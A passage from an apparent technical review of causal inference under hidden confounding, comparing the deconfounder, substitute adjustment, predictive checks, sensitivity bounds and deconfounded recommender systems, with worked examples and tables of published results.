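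According to Grimmer and colleagues, the largest reduction in RMSE that Wang and Blei reported in the genetic simulations was 3%. When Grimmer and colleagues replicated these simulations, the deconfounder was less accurate than naive regression for the variants that had an effect, which are the ones geneticists are looking for. It was also slightly less accurate in the second medical simulation. They conclude in the published paper that neither method consistently outperforms the other.

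They accept that a substitute could be more efficient when many causes reflect a few latent variables and the researcher knows the right factor model, but in 2020 they knew of no simulation that had demonstrated this.

### Stan Lee's cameos

The film study shows how large the remaining bias can be with real data. Grimmer and colleagues regressed log revenue on indicators for all 901 actors, with and without a 50-dimensional substitute from Poisson factorisation. The table lists the three largest estimates from each regression, each expressed as the factor by which an actor multiplies a film's revenue.

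| Regression | Largest estimates |
|---|---|
| Naive regression | Stan Lee 9.3, John Ratzenberger 9.3, Sacha Baron Cohen 7.1 |
| Deconfounder, original factorisation | Stan Lee 9.3, John Ratzenberger 8.3, Sacha Baron Cohen 8.1 |
| Deconfounder, factorisation run again | Courteney Cox 15.3, Tom Cruise 14.7, John Ratzenberger 11.1 |
| Adjustment for the film's budget | Sacha Baron Cohen 6.9, Brian Doyle Murray 4.1, Conrad Vernon 4.0 |

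Stan Lee, who co-created many of Marvel's comic-book heroes, appeared briefly in films about them, for about 200 seconds in total. The original deconfounder estimated that his appearances multiplied each film's revenue by about nine and brought in $15.5 billion altogether. The naive estimate, made without the substitute, was almost the same. Rerunning the same factorisation put a different actor at the top of the ranking, so the order depends partly on where the fitting algorithm starts.

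The subset deconfounder gave equally odd results. Its largest estimate was a factor of 13.5 for Jess Harnell, whose credits in the data are mainly voice work in the expensive *Transformers* films.

Budget is an obvious shared confounder, since it pays for stars and reflects how much a studio expects a film to earn. Wang and Blei had argued that adjusting for shared confounders is unnecessary once the model includes the substitute. When Grimmer and colleagues adjusted for budget, Stan Lee dropped out of the top five and the estimates became much smaller, though probably still too large. Budget is an imperfect control because signing a star can raise it, though a cameo would hardly do so. After seeing a draft of the criticism in July 2020, Wang and Blei posted code for the film study that adjusts for budget and running time.

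Naive regression produces almost the same error about Stan Lee. Strong infinite confounding is implausible for films, because casts are finite and some producers work repeatedly with the same few actors. Grimmer and colleagues do not recommend naive regression either. They advise researchers to measure confounders directly or find a better research design.

### Adjusted regression as the target

Adams and Hansen (2025), in *Substitute Adjustment via Recovery of Latent Variables*, accept much of this criticism but think the deconfounder is still useful for a more modest purpose. They separate the statistical method from its causal interpretation and call it substitute adjustment. For a variable Xᵢ, it estimates

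E[ E(Y | Xᵢ = x, X₋ᵢ) ]

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the other variables. This is the mean outcome at Xᵢ = x after adjustment for everything else in the dataset. It equals the mean potential outcome if the other variables account for all the confounding. Otherwise it describes an association, which may still be of interest. A geneticist who wants to predict disease risk, for example, can use the predictive value that a variant adds even if the variant is not a cause.

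Adams and Hansen prove that a latent variable Z can replace all the other variables if the observed variables are independent given Z and Z can be recovered exactly even after leaving out any one of them. They assume infinitely many variables because they consider exact recovery from a finite number implausible. They also restrict the method to one variable at a time and consider Wang and Blei's aim of estimating the effect of changing all the causes together too ambitious.

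Adams and Hansen view using a substitute as assuming that the other variables matter only through a simple summary. If the assumption is right, a regression on the summary needs less data than one that has to learn the whole relationship. Like Wang and Blei, they note that researchers can learn the latent variable from data without outcomes. They add that researchers can run millions of small regressions when a single regression on millions of variables would be impractical.

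### Recovering a class instead of a continuous factor

Most of Adams and Hansen's theory concerns a latent variable with a finite number of classes. The method estimates each class's average profile across the variables, assigns every person to the nearest profile, and then compares people within each class. With the subset deconfounder, holding a weighted sum of the causes fixed forces some of them down when another goes up. Comparing people within classes largely avoids this problem, because the causes can still vary independently within a correctly assigned class.

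The remaining danger is mislabelling. Let β̂_sub be the estimate with assigned classes and β̂ the estimate with the true classes. Adams and Hansen prove that

|β̂_sub − β̂| ≤ (2√2/ρ²) · √(δ/α) · ‖y‖/‖xᵢ‖

Here δ is the share of people with the wrong label, and α is the share in the smallest class, whether true or assigned. The quantity ρ measures how much Xᵢ varies within classes, and ‖y‖/‖xᵢ‖ is the size of the outcome relative to that of Xᵢ. The bound shrinks with the square root of δ, so cutting the labelling errors to a quarter halves it.

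The bound is loose. With ten equal classes, ρ = 0.75 and 2% of people mislabelled, it still allows an error of more than twice ‖y‖/‖xᵢ‖. It is mainly useful for showing that the error vanishes as the labels improve.

The labels improve with more variables, provided that the class profiles keep getting further apart. If the variables have no heavy tails and the squared distance between profiles grows in proportion to the number of variables, the mislabelling rate falls exponentially. The substitute then does as well as the true classes in large samples, as long as the number of variables grows faster than the logarithm of the number of people. Genetic variants have no heavy tails, because each takes only the values 0, 1 and 2. If heavy tails are allowed, the theory requires the number of variables to grow faster than the number of people.

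Adams and Hansen tested the method on simulated data with 10 classes. A thousand variables affected the outcome, but only some were observed. Their effects were random numbers between −1 and 1, and class membership could also have its own effect. In large samples, the method assigned about 7% of people to the wrong class with 125 observed variables, and about 2% with 175.

They compared substitute adjustment with five other estimators in samples of 50 to 1,000 people:

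- Ridge regression on all the observed variables.
- "Focal" ridge regression, which doesn't penalise the variable of interest.
- Ridge regression on the variables and the assigned classes.
- The focal version of that regression.
- Double machine learning, which used boosted decision trees to predict the outcome and the variable of interest from the other variables, and then related the two sets of prediction errors.

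When class had no effect of its own, substitute adjustment, the two focal regressions and double machine learning performed about equally well. When it did have an effect, the focal regression with assigned classes was the most accurate of the four. Substitute adjustment was about as accurate with 175 variables and slightly less accurate with 125. Focal ridge regression and double machine learning were the least accurate, and their disadvantage grew with the effect of class. With 200 or more variables and a large enough sample, substitute adjustment was almost as accurate as adjustment for the true classes.

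The two ordinary ridge regressions also had small errors, especially the one with assigned classes. Adams and Hansen warn against reading much into this, because the true effects were centred on zero and the ridge penalty pulls estimates toward zero.

These simulations provide the kind of example that Grimmer and colleagues had found missing. The decision trees had access to the same variables, but with at most 1,000 people they did not learn the class structure well enough to match a method that assumed it. The conditions were favourable, however, because the latent model was correct and the method was given the correct number of classes. Adams and Hansen did not test the method with the wrong number of classes or with variables that are dependent within a class, and they expect its performance to break down in those cases.

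### Regressions built for dense confounding

Other methods correct naive regression without estimating a substitute for each person. They assume dense confounding, which means that each confounder affects many of the causes. This condition is related to strong infinite confounding. The bias then consists of many small errors, like the 0.01 per cause in the example with 100 causes. If only a few causes have real effects, those effects can be distinguished from the small errors.

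Spectral deconfounding (Ćevid et al., 2020) uses this contrast. It shrinks the largest singular values of the matrix of causes, because dense confounders act mostly along the corresponding directions. It then applies the same transformation to the outcome and fits a lasso. The doubly debiased lasso (Guo, Ćevid and Bühlmann, 2022) corrects individual estimates for both hidden confounding and the lasso's shrinkage, and provides confidence intervals.

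Adams and Hansen note that linearity and sparse effects are central to spectral deconfounding and the doubly debiased lasso, while their own results require neither. These two methods, however, do not need to assign each person to the right class.

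## What can be checked in the data, and what cannot

Every method so far depends on assumptions about an unmeasured variable, so it matters which of those assumptions data could contradict. Wang and Blei present the deconfounder as an improvement because it replaces an untestable assumption, unconfoundedness given the measured covariates, with a factor model of the causes that researchers can check against data. The deconfounder still requires the untestable assumption that there are no unobserved single-cause confounders, but Wang and Blei consider this weaker than unconfoundedness.

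### The predictive check

Wang and Blei test the factor model on causes that it has not seen:

1. Hide a random selection of each unit's causes, and fit the factor model to the rest.
2. For each unit, calculate the posterior distribution of the latent variable Z from the causes that are still visible, a_obs.
3. Simulate replicas of the hidden causes by drawing Z from this distribution and then drawing the causes given Z.
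4. Measure how probable the model makes the real hidden causes, a_held, by

   t(a_held) = E[ log p(a_held | Z) | a_obs ]

   and calculate the same quantity for each replica.
5. Take the share of replicas with a lower t than the real data. This is the predictive score.

If the model is right, the real values are like one more replica, so the ideal score is around 0.5. A score near zero means the model assigns the real data a lower probability than almost all the data it generates. Wang and Blei accept scores above 0.1. They call this threshold subjective but say models that pass it often give satisfactory causal estimates.

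With one hidden cause and a normal factor model, the score is the share of replicas that lie further from the model's prediction than the real value does. A real value 0.67 standard deviations from the prediction scores 0.5, and one 1.64 standard deviations away scores 0.1.

### Dependence that the score can miss

The argument for the deconfounder requires the causes to be independent given the substitute. Imai and Jiang therefore identify this independence as the property to check, and consider it an advantage of the method that it can be checked. Grimmer and colleagues object that the predictive score is poorly suited to checking independence because it measures overall fit.

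Suppose that 100 causes, each with a standard normal distribution, form 50 pairs, and that a hidden confounder gives the two causes in each pair a correlation of 0.9. A model that treats all the causes as independent standard normal variables misses these correlations, and its latent variable would remove no confounding. But if the researcher hides one cause per unit, the hidden values have exactly the distribution that the model predicts. The average score is therefore 0.5, and the model passes the check even though its predictions are imprecise.

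Testing independence directly is complicated because the substitute is a function of the causes, so the causes can be correlated given the substitute even when the model is correct. Suppose that each of m causes equals Z plus independent noise of the same variance, and that the researcher fits the correct model. Among units with the same substitute, any two causes then have a correlation of −1/(m − 1), which is −0.5 with three causes and about −0.01 with 100. A researcher with few causes would have to compare the observed correlations with those in data simulated from the model, rather than with zero.

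A failed test is also hard to interpret. Imai and Jiang point out that the remaining dependence may come from a confounder that the substitute missed, a factor model of the wrong form, or causes that affect one another.

### Passing the check and getting the effect right

Even a perfect test of the factor model could not show whether the estimated effects are correct, because the test does not use the outcome. In D'Amour's linear example, very different effects are compatible with the same distribution of causes, so a factor model gets the same score whichever effects are true. Wang and Blei also recommend checking how well the outcome model predicts held-out outcomes. This check can expose a poor outcome model, but it cannot show which effects are true in D'Amour's example either.

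In a supplement to *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, Grimmer and colleagues tested whether the score at least predicts accuracy in practice. They simulated 10,000 units with 100 causes, each a count. The logarithm of each cause's expected count depended on a single confounder and its square. The effects of the causes were 0.8, −0.6, 0.4 and −1.2, repeated 25 times. The flexible factor model was a deep exponential family, a type of probabilistic neural network, with layers of five, three and one latent variables. The simpler alternative was principal component analysis with two dimensions. Both supplied substitutes for the subset deconfounder.

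| Method | Average RMSE |
|---|---|
| Adjustment for the true confounder | 0.00 |
| Naive regression | 0.06 |
| Deconfounder, principal component analysis | 0.11 |
| Deconfounder, flexible model that passed the check | 0.35 |

The flexible model's average error was about the same whether it passed or failed the check. Some fits that passed had extremely large errors, and some that failed had small ones. Naive regression was more accurate than either version of the deconfounder in every simulated dataset.

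This is one design, and it tests a variant whose accuracy depends on the effects of the other causes. The result should still hold more widely, because accuracy depends on those effects and a check that uses only the causes contains no information about them. Grimmer and colleagues also found an error in the code they received for the genetic simulations, which set the hidden causes to zero instead of treating them as missing.

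### The number of latent dimensions

A researcher also has to choose how many dimensions the latent variable has. The substitute misses part of the confounding if there are too few, but if there are too many, it nearly copies the causes and leaves little variation for estimating their effects. Wang and Blei note that the noise variance in probabilistic principal component analysis shrinks as dimensions are added. They recommend checking how much each cause still varies given the substitute, because a low variance is a sign of limited overlap. If doctors always prescribe paracetamol and ibuprofen together, for example, the researcher should merge them into one cause.

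Predictive accuracy is an unreliable guide to the right number of latent factors, because leaving out a confounder that affects only a few causes may barely change it.

Grimmer and colleagues reran the smoking study, which has two causes, and showed how much the choice can matter. They fitted each quadratic factor model twenty times and kept the fit with the highest evidence lower bound. The table gives the deconfounder's RMSE divided by that of naive regression, so values below 1 mean the deconfounder had lower error.

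| Latent dimensions | First cause | Second cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 0.84 |

With two dimensions, the error is more than twice that of naive regression for one cause and less than a third of it for the other. A researcher couldn't see these errors in a real study, because the true effects are unknown. Grimmer and colleagues warn that the figures would probably change if someone repeated the fits, especially for models with at least as many dimensions as causes.

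### Holding out a block of proxies

For a single treatment with many proxies, a newer check also involves the treatment. In proximal balancing, which Jung proposed in September 2026, the researcher divides the proxies into blocks, such as several medical images taken before treatment, and sets one block aside. A neural network or other model then compresses the remaining proxies and the covariates into a summary that is meant to leave the treatment unrelated to both the held-out block and the covariates. If it does, the researcher adjusts for the summary in the usual way.

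To test this, Jung compares two predictions of each person's treatment. One uses the summary alone, and the other also uses the held-out block and the covariates. If the second is no more accurate, the held-out variables contain no further information about treatment. Let D be the root-mean-square difference between the two treatment probabilities in the population. If the probability of treatment given the summary always lies between η and 1 − η, then

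|bias| ≤ Γ · D / ( η(1 − η) )

With η = 0.1, the bias is at most about 11 times Γ · D. The researcher can estimate D, but Γ has to come from scientific knowledge or further assumptions. Γ describes how large a difference in mean potential outcomes could accompany a given difference in the held-out variables.

A pass therefore shows that treated and untreated people with the same summary have similar held-out proxies. To conclude that they are also comparable in the hidden confounder, one needs two further conditions:

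- Given the confounder and the retained variables, the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes and of the held-out block.
- Any difference in the hidden variables that would change the mean potential outcomes also changes the distribution of the held-out block or the covariates.

Jung includes a case that violates the second condition. In these simulations, the true effect is 1 and there are five blocks of proxies. Three blocks are plain noisy measurements of the confounder. The fifth also contains a variable that affects only the treatment, and that variable shifts the fourth block too.

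| Held-out block | Result of the check | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First (valid) | Valid choice | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Fourth | Passed in 396 of 400 datasets | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| Fifth | Failed in all 400 datasets | About 0.29 |

Treated and untreated people may differ in both the confounder and the variable that shifts the fourth block. The block still passes because these two differences can cancel, leaving it with the same distribution in both groups.

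Jung deals with this by trying many ways of dividing the blocks, discarding those that fail, and taking the median of the largest group of similar estimates. This reduced the average error to between 0.014 and 0.020 in the first 80 datasets. It works if the valid divisions outnumber any group of divisions that give the same wrong answer, but the check cannot confirm this assumption either.

An experiment with 5,856 chest X-rays of children shows a different limit. The hidden confounder was a severity score that a classifier had assigned to each image. Jung simulated the treatment and the outcome, again with a true effect of 1, and the unadjusted difference was about 2.1. On unaltered images, no region of the X-ray contained detectable extra information about treatment once the model had used the other regions. The adjusted estimate was still too high, at 1.13, because the image features captured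 only 91% of the variance in severity and the rest continued to confound the comparison.

### Reporting a range of effects

If the data don't determine how the confounder affects the outcome, a researcher can report every effect consistent with the data. *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Zheng, D'Amour and Franks, 2021) develops this approach for many causes.

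With a single treatment and a linear model, the bias depends on two unknown shares. One is the share of the treatment's variance that the confounder explains, R²_T. The other, R²_Y, is the share that it explains of the outcome variance left over after accounting for the treatment. The squared bias is

( R²_T / (1 − R²_T) ) · R²_Y · σ²_Y / σ²_T

where σ²_T is the variance of the treatment and σ²_Y is the leftover variance of the outcome. As R²_T approaches 1, the bias can become arbitrarily large. With many causes, a correct factor model determines how the confounder is related to them, so only its relation to the outcome is free. For one confounder,

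|bias| ≤ σ_Y · √R²_Y · d

where d is the difference in the expected confounder between the two sets of causes under comparison, divided by the standard deviation of the confounder given the causes. R²_Y cannot exceed 1, so the range is finite. With several confounders, the researcher also has to choose which combination of them affects the outcome, and Zheng and colleagues use the worst case by default.

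An example of the method has four causes whose loadings on one confounder are 2, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2. The noise in each cause and in the outcome has variance 1, and the confounder's effect on the outcome is 2.8. With unlimited data, the formula gives the following results for raising each cause from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0. The ranges allow R²_Y to take any value up to 1.

| Cause | True effect | Naive estimate | Range of possible effects |
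|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.03 | −1.31 to 1.37 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.74 | −1.08 to −0.41 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.53 to 1.06 |
| 4 | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.18 |

In data simulated by Zheng and colleagues, the first of four causes is closely tied to the confounder, so its effect could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The signs of the second and third effects are certain under the model, even if confounding explains all the leftover variance in the outcome. For the first and fourth causes, a robustness value gives the smallest share of that variance (R²_Y) that confounding would have to explain to reduce the effect to zero. It was about 0% for the first cause and 9% for the fourth.

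In this model, the naive estimate is always at the centre of the range, so no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error. This agrees with the finding that the deconfounder does not consistently improve on naive regression. The range widens as the causes determine the confounder more precisely, because the standard deviation in the denominator of d shrinks. But if the expected confounder is the same for two sets of causes, d is zero and the naive comparison between them is correct.

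These limits assume a Gaussian copula, which roughly means that the outcome rises or falls steadily with the confounder among units with the same causes. D'Amour's impossibility theorem does not make this assumption. Zheng and colleagues tried several other forms of dependence in the four-cause example, including a quadratic one, and the resulting effects stayed within the ranges.

The ranges also depend on the number of latent dimensions. For a one-unit change in a single cause, the largest possible bias can be rewritten as

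σ_Y · √( R²_Y · (1/λ − 1/v) )

where λ is the variance of the cause that the confounders leave unexplained, and v is the variance that the other causes leave unexplained. The data determine v, but λ comes from the factor model. Suppose that σ_Y, R²_Y and v are all 1. The largest bias is then 0.5 if λ is 0.8, 1 if λ is 0.5, and 3 if λ is 0.1. Extra dimensions usually lower λ and widen the range. A model with too few dimensions can give a narrow range that excludes the true effect.

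Prior knowledge can narrow the choice among possible sets of effects. Zheng and colleagues simulated a genetic study with 500 variants and three confounders, in which most true effects were small. They fitted a variational autoencoder to the variants, and the worst-case ranges contained 498 of the 500 true effects. They then selected the possible set of effects with the smallest total size and measured how well it separated variants with large effects from the rest, using the probability of ranking a large-effect variant above a small-effect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and naive regression gave 0.54. The selected effects gave 0.73 when the autoencoder had the correct three dimensions, but 0.61 when it had two and 0.64 when it had four.

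Zheng and colleagues also reanalysed Miao, Hu and colleagues' data on gene activity and weight in mice, using two factors instead of one because a plot of the singular values suggested two. Five genes had effects distinguishable from zero in a naive regression. For two of them, *Sirpa* and *Avpr1a*, confounding that explained less than 2% of the leftover variance in weight could reverse the sign of the effect. For *Gstm2*, confounding would have to explain 80% of that variance, although the gene's estimated effect was not the largest.

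A researcher can judge whether such a figure is plausible by comparing it with the share of the variance that an observed gene explains after accounting for the other genes. An unmeasured confounder would have to be far more important than any measured gene to explain 80%. The comparison covers only confounders that the two factors represent, so a variable that affects *Gstm2* and weight but no other gene could still account for the whole association.

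## Recommender systems: treating exposure as the cause

A company can check a recommender system's effect estimates against the truth by asking people to rate items picked at random and comparing those ratings with its predictions. Such a check is rarely possible in studies of smoking or genes.

A recommender has to predict how someone would rate a film if the system got them to watch it. This is a question about an intervention, but the available ratings come from people who chose the film or were shown it. Someone who admires a director will pick that director's films and tend to rate them highly, so the director affects both exposure and rating. Exposure to each film is a treatment, the rating is the outcome, and the catalogue as a whole provides many causes.

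Recommender systems usually use matrix factorisation, which predicts user u's rating of film i as θ_uᵀβ_i. Here θ_u describes the user's tastes and β_i the film's attributes, and the method learns both from observed ratings. The predictions have a causal meaning only if users' exposure to films was unrelated to how they would rate them.

### The deconfounded recommender

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018) applied the deconfounder to this problem in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, which appeared at a conference in 2020 as *Causal Inference for Recommender Systems*. Their method has four steps:

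1. Set a_ui = 1 if user u rated film i and 0 otherwise, and fit a Poisson factorisation, a_ui ~ Poisson(π_uᵀλ_i), in which the user vector π_u and the film vector λ_i have no negative entries.
2. Compute the fitted exposure, â_ui = E(π_uᵀλ_i | a). This is the substitute confounder.
3. Fit the rating model y_ui(a) = θ_uᵀβ_i · a + γ_u · â_ui + noise, with a separate coefficient γ_u for each user.
4. Predict each unseen film's rating by setting a = 1, and recommend the films with the highest predictions.

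A Poisson model allows counts above one, even though exposure is yes or no. Wang and colleagues use it because its computing time depends only on the number of ones in the matrix, and because it approximates the data well when most entries are zero.

Suppose four users have seen the films marked below. With a single latent factor and no priors, the fitted exposure is the user's total times the film's total, divided by the overall total of 10.

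| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | seen, 1.6 | seen, 1.2 | seen, 0.8 | seen, 0.4 |
| User B | seen, 1.2 | seen, 0.9 | seen, 0.6 | unseen, 0.3 |
| User C | seen, 0.8 | seen, 0.6 | unseen, 0.4 | unseen, 0.2 |
| User D | seen, 0.4 | unseen, 0.3 | unseen, 0.2 | unseen, 0.1 |

User B gave the first three films 5, 4 and 3 stars. For simplicity, this example assumes that B's taste term is the same for every film. Without the substitute, the model predicts B's average, 4 stars, for film 4. With the substitute, the ratings fit 1 + 3.33â exactly, and the model predicts 2 stars. B's ratings fall as the films become less likely choices for B, and the model extends that trend to film 4, which B never chose.

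The basic published model would adjust the prediction less, because it counts unrated films as zero-star ratings when it estimates γ_u. Film 4 then adds the equation 0 = 0.3γ, which lowers B's coefficient from 3.3 to 2.2 and raises the prediction to 2.7 stars. These zeros are a convention rather than users' opinions, and in real data they far outnumber the actual ratings.

The prediction for an unseen film is θ_uᵀβ_i + γ_u â_ui. The fitted exposure, â_ui, is approximately a product of a user vector and a film vector, so a plain matrix factorisation with enough dimensions could make the same predictions. The exposure step helps by learning some of the films' attributes from who watched what. This information about taste can improve predictions even when there is no confounding.

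### What the guarantee requires

Wang and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct expected rating if the number of films grows without limit and no confounder affects exposure to only one film. Their proof uses the deconfounder's theorem about changing some of the causes, since each rating concerns one film. A film shot in a user's home town could violate the second condition, because the setting may lead the user both to watch it and to like it but doesn't affect the user's other choices.

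The deconfounder also assumes that the causes do not affect one another. On a streaming service they usually do, since watching one film changes what the system offers next. The factor model may then capture the behaviour of the old recommender along with the users' shared tastes.

The method also counts some exposed users as unexposed, such as those who saw a film advertised and ignored it or watched it without leaving a rating. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* that learning preferences without exposure information can give inconsistent results.

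### Chosen ratings and randomised ratings

Researchers normally test a recommender by hiding some ratings and predicting them. This cannot show that a method has removed confounding, because the hidden ratings come from the same self-selected people as the rest.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20% are horror fans who would give a certain horror film 5 stars, and the rest would give it 2. If 90% of the fans and 5% of the others watch it, the film gets 180 ratings of 5 and 40 ratings of 2, for an average of 4.45. If everyone watched it, the average would be 2.6. The table compares the mean squared errors of two models that each predict one number for all users.

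| Prediction for everyone | Error on ratings people chose to give | Error on randomly chosen users |
|---|---|---|
| 4.45 | 1.34 | 4.88 |
| 2.60 | 4.78 | 1.44 |

The confounded prediction scores much better than the unconfounded one on the ordinary test, but worse on the randomised test. A method that removes confounding may therefore look worse on ordinary data.

Two public datasets have randomised test sets. In Yahoo! R3, 15,400 users gave more than 300,000 ratings to songs they had chosen, and 5,400 of them also rated ten songs picked at random. In Coat, 290 people each rated 24 coats of their own choice and 16 random ones, from a range of 300. A good score on random items shows that predictions remain accurate under intervention, but not that adjusting for confounding made them accurate, since better information about taste would also raise the score.

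### The results reported in 2018

Wang and colleagues first simulated 5,000 users and 5,000 items with a hidden confounder for each user. They compared their method, the deconfounded recommender, with three kinds of matrix factorisation and with weighted versions of each, which give more weight to ratings that were unlikely to be observed. Every method became less accurate as confounding grew, but the deconfounded recommender lost the least accuracy. The simulated exposures came from a Poisson factor model cut off at one, so the method's exposure model was almost exactly right.

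On the real datasets, the mean squared errors for random items were as follows.

| Rating model | Yahoo! R3: plain | Yahoo! R3: weighted | Yahoo! R3: deconfounded | Coat: plain | Coat: weighted | Coat: deconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic factorisation | 1.963 | 1.893 | 1.768 | 1.422 | 1.358 | 1.341 |
| Poisson factorisation | 1.539 | 1.513 | 1.447 | 1.657 | 1.631 | 1.657 |
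| Weighted factorisation | 2.047 | 1.845 | 1.658 | 1.658 | 1.612 | 1.569 |

The deconfounded version had the lowest error in five of the six comparisons. But the choice of rating model mattered more than deconfounding. On Yahoo! R3, plain Poisson factorisation had lower error than the deconfounded versions of both other models. Wang and colleagues also measured NDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the best-liked items near the top. Weighted factorisation had the highest NDCG of the plain models on both datasets, and deconfounding raised it only from 0.820 to 0.823 on Yahoo! R3 and from 0.738 to 0.744 on Coat. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, and they set the weights in the competing method with a fixed formula instead of estimating them from the data.

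They also used two MovieLens datasets, which have no randomised ratings. They averaged the error film by film so that popular films would not dominate, but each film's ratings still came from the people who chose it. The deconfounded version beat plain factorisation in every comparison and beat the weighted version in five of six comparisons by squared error.

### Adding proxies for the confounder

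Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*, object that the deconfounded recommender does not identify the rating. They adapt D'Amour's binary example. In their version, half of all users have a hidden trait. Among users with a particular exposure history, 20% have the trait and 60% like the item. By their formula, the share of all users who would like the item could then be anything from 0.375 to 0.75, although they print a range of 0.33 to 0.78.

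The example leaves out an assumption they share with Wang and colleagues, that a rating depends on exposure to that item and no other. Suppose that users with a second history, which also includes the item, have the trait 60% of the time and like the item 70% of the time. The trait is then 40 points more common than among users with the first history, and liking is 10 points more common, so the trait must raise the chance of liking the item by 25 points, from 55% to 80%. The share of all users who would like the item is 67.5%. The other items in a user's history thus serve as proxies for the trait, as some causes do in Wang and Blei's argument. This fails if other items affect the rating, as when someone judges a sequel by the first film, or if the factor model is wrong.

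Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, iDCF, uses features of the user as proxies. For instance, the average price of recent purchases may indicate socio-economic status, which affects both what a shop displays and how satisfied the customer is. iDCF infers the confounder from the exposures and these features, using an identifiable autoencoder of the kind described earlier, and then includes it in a rating model. The proof uses Miao, Hu and colleagues' theorem about auxiliary variables, so the features must have no direct effect on ratings. A customer's spending habits could easily violate this condition.

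The methods were compared on random items from Coat, Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRand, a dataset of short videos. The table gives NDCG for the top five items.

| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.552 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| Deconfounded recommender | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.375 |
| Autoencoder substitute without proxies | 0.526 | 0.641 | 0.407 |
| iDCF | 0.574 | 0.646 | 0.409 |

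The deconfounded recommender was no better than plain factorisation, since all three differences were smaller than the variation between runs with different random seeds. Tuning may be one reason for the contrast with the 2018 results. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings using 30% of the randomised ratings, while Wang and colleagues used only self-selected ratings.

iDCF came first on all three datasets. But on Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRand, about 95% of its gain over plain factorisation was already there without the proxies. Most of the improvement must therefore come from a more flexible model of exposure, and Zhang and colleagues' objection about identification applies to that version too. Only on Coat, the smallest dataset, did the proxies make a large difference.

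In simulated data with a known confounder, the proxies helped recover it. The correlation between the estimated and true confounder was 0.84 with proxies and 0.61 without them. When the exposures were very noisy, it was 0.61 with proxies and 0.07 without them. The effect on recommendations was small. With little exposure noise and the strongest confounding tested, NDCG was 0.837 for iDCF, 0.823 without proxies and 0.822 for plain factorisation.

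*Causal Disentanglement with Network Information for Debiased Recommendations* (Sheth, Guo and colleagues, 2022) takes its extra information from social networks. Friends tend to have similar tastes and to influence one another, so a user's friends provide noisy evidence of hidden traits such as a tendency to conform. The model divides what it learns about each user and item into a part that predicts exposure, a part that predicts ratings and a part that affects both. But if friends' opinions directly change a user's ratings, the network is more than a proxy for that user's own traits.

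### Front-door adjustment

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering*, avoid estimating the confounder at all. Front-door adjustment uses a mediator M that carries the whole effect of the treatment and that the confounder does not influence. The researcher estimates the treatment's effect on M and then M's effect on the outcome, and combines the two. Here the mediator is the item's fixed features, such as a laptop's brand and memory. The estimated preference of user u for item v is

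Σ_m P(m | v) Σ_v′ P(v′ | u) P(y | u, v′, m)

The last factor is the preference for another item v′ that has features m. This combination almost never exists, because each item has its own features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity is not identifiable. They add a little noise to each item's features and use similar items to estimate preferences for the missing combinations, so the causal formula depends on extrapolation.

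They could not use Coat or Yahoo! R3, which lack the text or images needed for the features, so they took ratings from Amazon and Yelp and built skewed test sets in which popular items appear less often. NDCG for the top five on these test sets was as follows.

| Method | Electronics | CDs and vinyl | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.101 |
| Deconfounded recommender | 0.032 | 0.157 | 0.112 |
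| Front-door method | 0.093 | 0.229 | 0.118 |

A version with the same features but no front-door formula did much worse than the full method, so the features alone do not explain the gain. But every rating in the skewed test sets comes from someone who chose the item, so the comparison can show only that the method does better on unpopular items. A simulation with no confounding in the test data gives more direct evidence. Matrix factorisation scored 0.120, the deconfounded recommender 0.129 and the front-door method 0.144, though the data were generated from the causal graph that the front-door method assumes.

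### Bounds and correlated errors

Another group of methods starts from inverse-probability weighting, in which a rating that had a 10% chance of being observed gets a weight of 10. A hidden confounder makes the true chance different from the estimated one. In 2022 Ding and colleagues assumed that it changes the odds of exposure by at most a factor Γ, which puts the true weight between

1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/p − 1)Γ

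where p is the estimated chance. For p = 0.1 and Γ = 2, the range is 5.5 to 19. Their method trains the recommender against the worst weights within the bounds. It protects against a limited amount of confounding without estimating the confounder, but someone has to choose Γ.

Li (2026) argues in *PUID* that a single Γ is too crude because hidden factors matter more for users and items with sparse profiles. Li therefore calculates a separate Γ for each user-item pair from how much the observed features reduce uncertainty about exposure. Li argues that hidden confounding is weak when the observed features predict exposure well, but the printed formula contradicts this by giving such pairs a larger Γ and so wider bounds. A supporting experiment finds that observed and hidden features both reduce uncertainty about exposure, but this result is guaranteed because extra information can never increase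 uncertainty on average.

On random items from Coat, personal bounds raised NDCG for the top five from 0.608 to 0.618 with simple weighting, and from 0.616 to 0.617 with a doubly robust method. On Yahoo! R3, the gains were 0.003 and 0.007, respectively. On KuaiRec, the doubly robust method ranked items better without bounds, with an NDCG for the top 50 of 0.674 compared with 0.652 with them. Li gives no margins of error and did not test the deconfounded recommender.

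In *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, Shuqiang Zhang, Yuchao Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume a specific form for the confounding. A user rates an item if g_o(x) + U_O is above zero, and the preference is g_r(x) + U_R, where x stands for the observed features. The two errors are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Economists use the same kind of model for wages, which they observe only for people who work. Among rated items, the average preference is

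g_r(x) + ρ · φ(g_o(x)) / Φ(g_o(x))

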